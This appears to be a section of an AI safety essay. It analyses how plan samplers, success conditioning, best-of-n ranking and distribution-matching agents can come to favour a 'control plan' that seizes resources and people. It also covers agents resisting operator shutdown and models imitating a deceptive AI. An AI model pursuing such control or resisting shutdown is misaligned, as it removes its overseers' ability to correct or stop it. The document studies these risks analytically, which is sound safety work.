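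Another problem is that the network can know things its answers don't reflect. In the keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That distinction helps a guardrail only if missing knowledge shows up as uncertainty. If the network has learned that a chemical is toxic but its answer doesn't reflect this, the guardrail may approve the chemical even though the estimator hasn't lied.

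LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the paper as a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. The title overstates the theorem, which only limits the probability of a dangerous estimator, and only if C and R are small. The paper reports no experiments.

*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with Bengio, mentions critics who doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They also worry it will arrive too late, because the most capable AI systems are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match. Bengio now believes the same predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The June theorem doesn't cover such agents, and the paper leaves their safety to future work.

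## Sampling plans that are likely to succeed

In their 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that sampling probable plans might mimic reward maximization. They also warn that if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may produce a plan that exploits a loophole in them.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes a design that moves planning out of the predictor and into scaffolding, which receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, for the guardrail to check. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues covers only the predictor, so how dangerous the plans are depends partly on how the scaffolding finds them, which it could do by sampling.

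### Planning as inference

Planning as inference turns the choice of a plan into a question about evidence. Suppose we learn that a task succeeded, and ask which plan was behind it. By Bayes' rule,

P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success)

The prior, P(plan), is the plan's probability before anyone considers whether it would work, which could be how often people would propose the plan. P(success) is the average success rate of plans drawn from the prior. A system that samples from the left-hand side is a base-weighted sampler whose reward is the plan's chance of success. The approach goes back at least to 2003, according to the short history in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026).

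This example uses invented numbers to compare two plans for the same task. The ordinary plan has a prior of 0.999 and succeeds 1% of the time. The control plan, which first gains control of money, computers and anyone who might interfere, has a prior of 0.001 and succeeds 90% of the time. Multiplying each prior by the chance of success gives 0.00999 for the ordinary plan and 0.0009 for the control plan, so the sampler picks the control plan 8.3% of the time, while a maximizer always picks it.

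If the goal is harder, the ordinary plan works less often. The table keeps everything about the control plan the same:

| Ordinary plan succeeds | Sampler picks the control plan | Maximizer picks the control plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | always |
| 10% | 0.9% | always |
| 1% | 8.3% | always |
| 0.1% | 47% | always |
| 0.01% | 90% | always |

On the hardest goal, the sampler behaves much like a maximizer, even without a higher reward exponent. A bound like the quantilizer's still applies, but it weakens as the goal gets harder. No plan's chance of success exceeds 1, so the sampler can't make any plan more than 1/P(success) times as likely as under the prior. That factor is 92 when the ordinary plan succeeds 1% of the time and 1,000 when it succeeds 0.01% of the time.

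The sampler also depends on the control plan more than the 8.3% figure suggests. If a program carries out the sampled plans for the 1% goal, they succeed 8.4% of the time, and 89% of those successes come from the control plan. A second system that learned to imitate the successes would use the control plan 89% of the time, and a third trained on the second's successes would use it 99.9% of the time. Each round of imitation has the same effect as raising the reward exponent by one.

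### How cautious is conditioning on success?

Developers already train language models in rounds like these. They have a model attempt a task, then train it to imitate the attempts that succeed. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes this method as conservative. If the imitation is exact, a round can't lower the success rate. The relative improvement at each decision is at least the action-influence, which is the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. The two are equal when there is only one decision.

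In Russo's example, a player chooses between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A player who starts by choosing evenly and then imitates the winning plays will pick the better machine 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. In cases like this, the method fails by hardly changing anything, which is easy to notice and does little harm.

For the two plans, however, the same formula gives an action-influence of 6.7 for the 1% goal and 809 for the 0.01% goal, so conditioning on success changes the policy most when a rare plan is the only one that works. Russo proves that a policy can't give much probability to a rare action under a fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. A fixed KL limit is far looser. But conditioning on success sets the chi-squared limit equal to the action-influence,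 so the limit grows with the rare plan's advantage. The guarantee also concerns the success rate, which the control plan raises.

Developers can calculate the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies without running the new one. Russo suggests using it to estimate improvement. Developers could also treat a very large value as a warning, since it would show that the successes came from something the old policy rarely did.

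The definition of success also matters. In another of Russo's examples, one slot machine reliably pays about 0.9, while 99 others average 0.5 and usually pay close to 0 or 1. Counting any payout above a fairly high threshold as a success helps find the reliable machine, but if the threshold is too high, the method favors the volatile machines and the average payout falls. At a threshold of 0.99, a typical volatile machine succeeds about 6% of the time and the reliable one only 1.5%. Asking for plans that achieve near-perfect results may therefore produce risky ones.

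### Are successful plans usually dangerous?

The two-plan example assumes that gaining control helps a great deal. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives a general argument for this. Suppose a plan is drawn at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all those that would achieve something extremely hard, such as inventing fast computer emulations of human brains. According to the essay, carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone. Achieving such a goal usually takes capabilities that are also enough for many other dangerous things. Plans that gather resources and remove threats succeed more often, and people are both a resource and a potential threat. On this view, the plans themselves are dangerous, whether or not the system that finds them has goals.

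The preference for short plans counts against this conclusion. A plan that includes taking over the world has to describe how to do it, and each extra bit of description halves its prior. In the two-plan example, the control plan's low prior is equivalent to about 10 extra bits. Its higher success rate makes up for 6.5 bits when the goal is easier and 13 bits when it is harder, so the sampler favors it only for the harder goal. If taking control required 50 extra bits, the control plan would have to succeed about 10^15 times as often as the ordinary one to be sampled as often. If there were many different ways to take control, however, their probabilities would add up, as with theories that contain hidden agendas. The argument is therefore most convincing for goals that no simple, ordinary plan has a realistic chance of reaching, but the essay doesn't identify which goals those are.

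A similar problem arises when people ask a language model for text that would be very hard to write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the best explanation for such a game was that exceptional people had played it, but by 2022 the players were almost certainly computers. Similarly, if a model is asked to predict a complete solution to AI alignment published a year from now, people are so unlikely to produce one in time that the model may instead predict what a deceptive AI would write to manipulate its readers. The prior over human authors protects the user only if the request is for something people might plausibly write. The paper nevertheless considers careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models.

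### Keeping the best of many draws

People who use a generator often ask for many candidates and keep the one that ranks highest. Suppose a user draws 50 plans from the sampler for the 1% goal and keeps the plan with the best chance of success. The control plan wins if it appears even once, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0826)^50 = 98.7%

With 10 draws, the probability is 58%. The sampler is still sampling as intended, but the user's ranking makes the overall process close to a maximizer.

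This is the best-of-k rule from the Pac-Man example, usually called best-of-n. A standard formula says how far it moves the distribution:

KL(best-of-n ‖ one draw) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely comes up twice among the n draws.

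For 50 draws, the formula gives 2.9 nats, and the exact figure for the two plans is 2.4. Although 2.4 nats is less than the budget of 10 or 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher had, it is enough to take the control plan from 8% to 99%.

Best-of-n has a stricter limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a version of the formula for the Rényi divergence, and at the highest orders it approaches ln n. So best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The limit is useful only if the original distribution makes the bad plan rare. If the user had drawn the 50 plans from the prior, the control plan would have won only 4.9% of the time. But the sampler had already made it 83 times as likely before the user ranked the plans.

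The same thing happens with theories. In the earlier drug example, theory C, which implied that the drug was harmless, had a posterior probability of 50%. A researcher who samples seven theories and keeps the most probable one will keep C 99.2% of the time. A single draw with a reward exponent of 8 would give the same result. This procedure uses the sampler as a maximizer and loses the warning about toxicity, which averaging over the seven theories would preserve.

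Nobody can carry out the average of several plans, but a user could pick one of the 50 at random. This brings the probability of the control plan back to 8.3%, but gives up most of the benefit of generating 50 plans. Selection can also happen without anyone ranking plans on purpose. If 50 companies each sample one plan and carry it out, and their competitors copy whichever company does best, the control plan may spread.

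### Matching a distribution over outcomes

A target distribution over plans doesn't specify how often each outcome should occur in the world. Designers could instead give an agent a target distribution over outcomes, and this changes the argument. Suppose an event turns out as A or B equally often if the agent does nothing, and the target is 90% A and 10% B. The agent can't reach the target by randomizing its own choices if those choices have no effect. If it can decide the outcome in a fraction c of cases and chance decides the rest, the highest probability of A it can achieve is

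c + (1 − c)/2

This equals 0.9 when c is 0.8, so the agent needs control in 80% of cases.

A maximizer that wanted A would benefit from control in all cases, whereas the matching agent gains nothing from control in the last 20%. That is an advantage, but the matching agent may still need a lot of control. If its operators would shut it down half the time and the target gives shutdown a probability of 10%, it has to prevent four out of five shutdowns. Even if the target gives shutdown a probability of 50%, the agent has to resist when the operators decide to shut it down permanently.

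A low prior on dangerous plans doesn't help here, because the target covers only outcomes. In the two-plan example, if the target is to succeed half the time and the ordinary plan works 1% of the time, the agent has to use the control plan 55% of the time, however rarely a person would choose it. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes the related point that planning as inference conditions actions on success and needs no desired distribution over outcomes, and it questions whether specifying one is a good idea.

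A detailed theory of agents that match distributions comes from Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*. Their agent minimizes

KL(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z))

where x is everything the agent senses, z is its internal variables, such as beliefs and actions, p is the actual distribution and τ is the target. The agent can't change what it has already sensed, so for past inputs it can reduce the divergence only by changing its beliefs. Future inputs depend partly on its actions. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that this is how minimizing a divergence can produce control. In Hafner and his co-authors' words, such agents use actions "to align the world with their beliefs".

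Ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus is a special case in which the target is proportional to exp(reward). How much the agent seeks control for its own sake depends on the target. If the target treats actions and inputs as unrelated, the agent only gets a bonus for varying its actions. If the target models how actions affect inputs, the agent also gets a bonus for having more influence over what it will sense. The most influence an agent could have from a given situation is called its empowerment. An agent that is switched off has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably move to any of four rooms has an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

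Hafner and colleagues expect such an agent to settle into a niche, a range of situations it can predict and remain in despite outside disturbances. They see this as a promising way to build adaptable agents. It is less appealing for safety, because an operator trying to switch the agent off is also an outside disturbance. Their paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be.

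Their work draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent prefers some distribution over states or observations. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that one part of the quantity these agents minimize is "risk", the KL divergence between the states an agent expects under a policy and the states it prefers. Someone generally has to specify the preferences in advance. The agents also act to reduce their uncertainty. *Active Inference* (2026) hypothesizes that such exploration increases empowerment, because understanding an environment makes it easier to control. But having a preference can reduce the control an agent actually exercises. For example, a footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball anywhere, but if she wants to score, the only sensible direction is toward the goal.

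Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity alone can lead to power-seeking, even when power brings no immediate reward. Their proof does not fully support this claim. It uses a measure that combines how closely the agent's policy matches the optimal one with how much the agent's actions influence the future. It shows that learning improves the match, but not that the agent looks for situations where it has more influence.

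### When a low prior protects

The best defense of sampling plans is that extreme plans are rare to begin with and a sampler takes this into account. A maximizer ignores it. Suppose the prior probability of the control plan is one in a million instead of one in a thousand:

| Ordinary plan succeeds | Control plan, one draw | Control plan, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0002% | 0.009% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.4% |
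| 0.01% | 0.9% | 36% |

A maximizer would pick the control plan in every row. For a modest goal and a single draw, the sampler has about a two-in-a-million chance of picking it. Sampling gives less protection when the goal is hard or when users keep the best of many draws.

It also weakens when an agent repeatedly samples plans and carries them out. With the original prior and the 1% goal, an agent that carries out one sampled plan a day has a 98.7% chance of using the control plan at least once in 50 days. With a prior of one in a million, the chance is 0.4%. If gaining control is hard to reverse, using the control plan once may be enough to give the agent lasting control.

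All of this depends on having the right prior. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text, prompted to describe how a good person would do the task. A single answer should then be roughly as safe and as capable as a plan from such a person. Prompting for an extremely capable person, or ranking many answers, produces stronger plans that are further from what people normally do. At that point the model might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Ranking also adds little for the computing power it uses, since 50 draws take 50 times as much as one and provide only 5.6 bits of selection.

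A guardrail can lower the probability of dangerous plans further. Suppose it blocks 99 out of 100 control plans and approves every ordinary one. With the original prior and the 0.01% goal, the control plan's share of approved plans falls from 90% to 8.3%, the same as for a goal a hundred times easier with no guardrail.

If the user then keeps the best of 50 approved plans, that plan is again a control plan 98.7% of the time, because ranking by success favors the control plans that the guardrail missed. The guardrail could miss no more than about one control plan in 45,000 to keep that risk below 1%.
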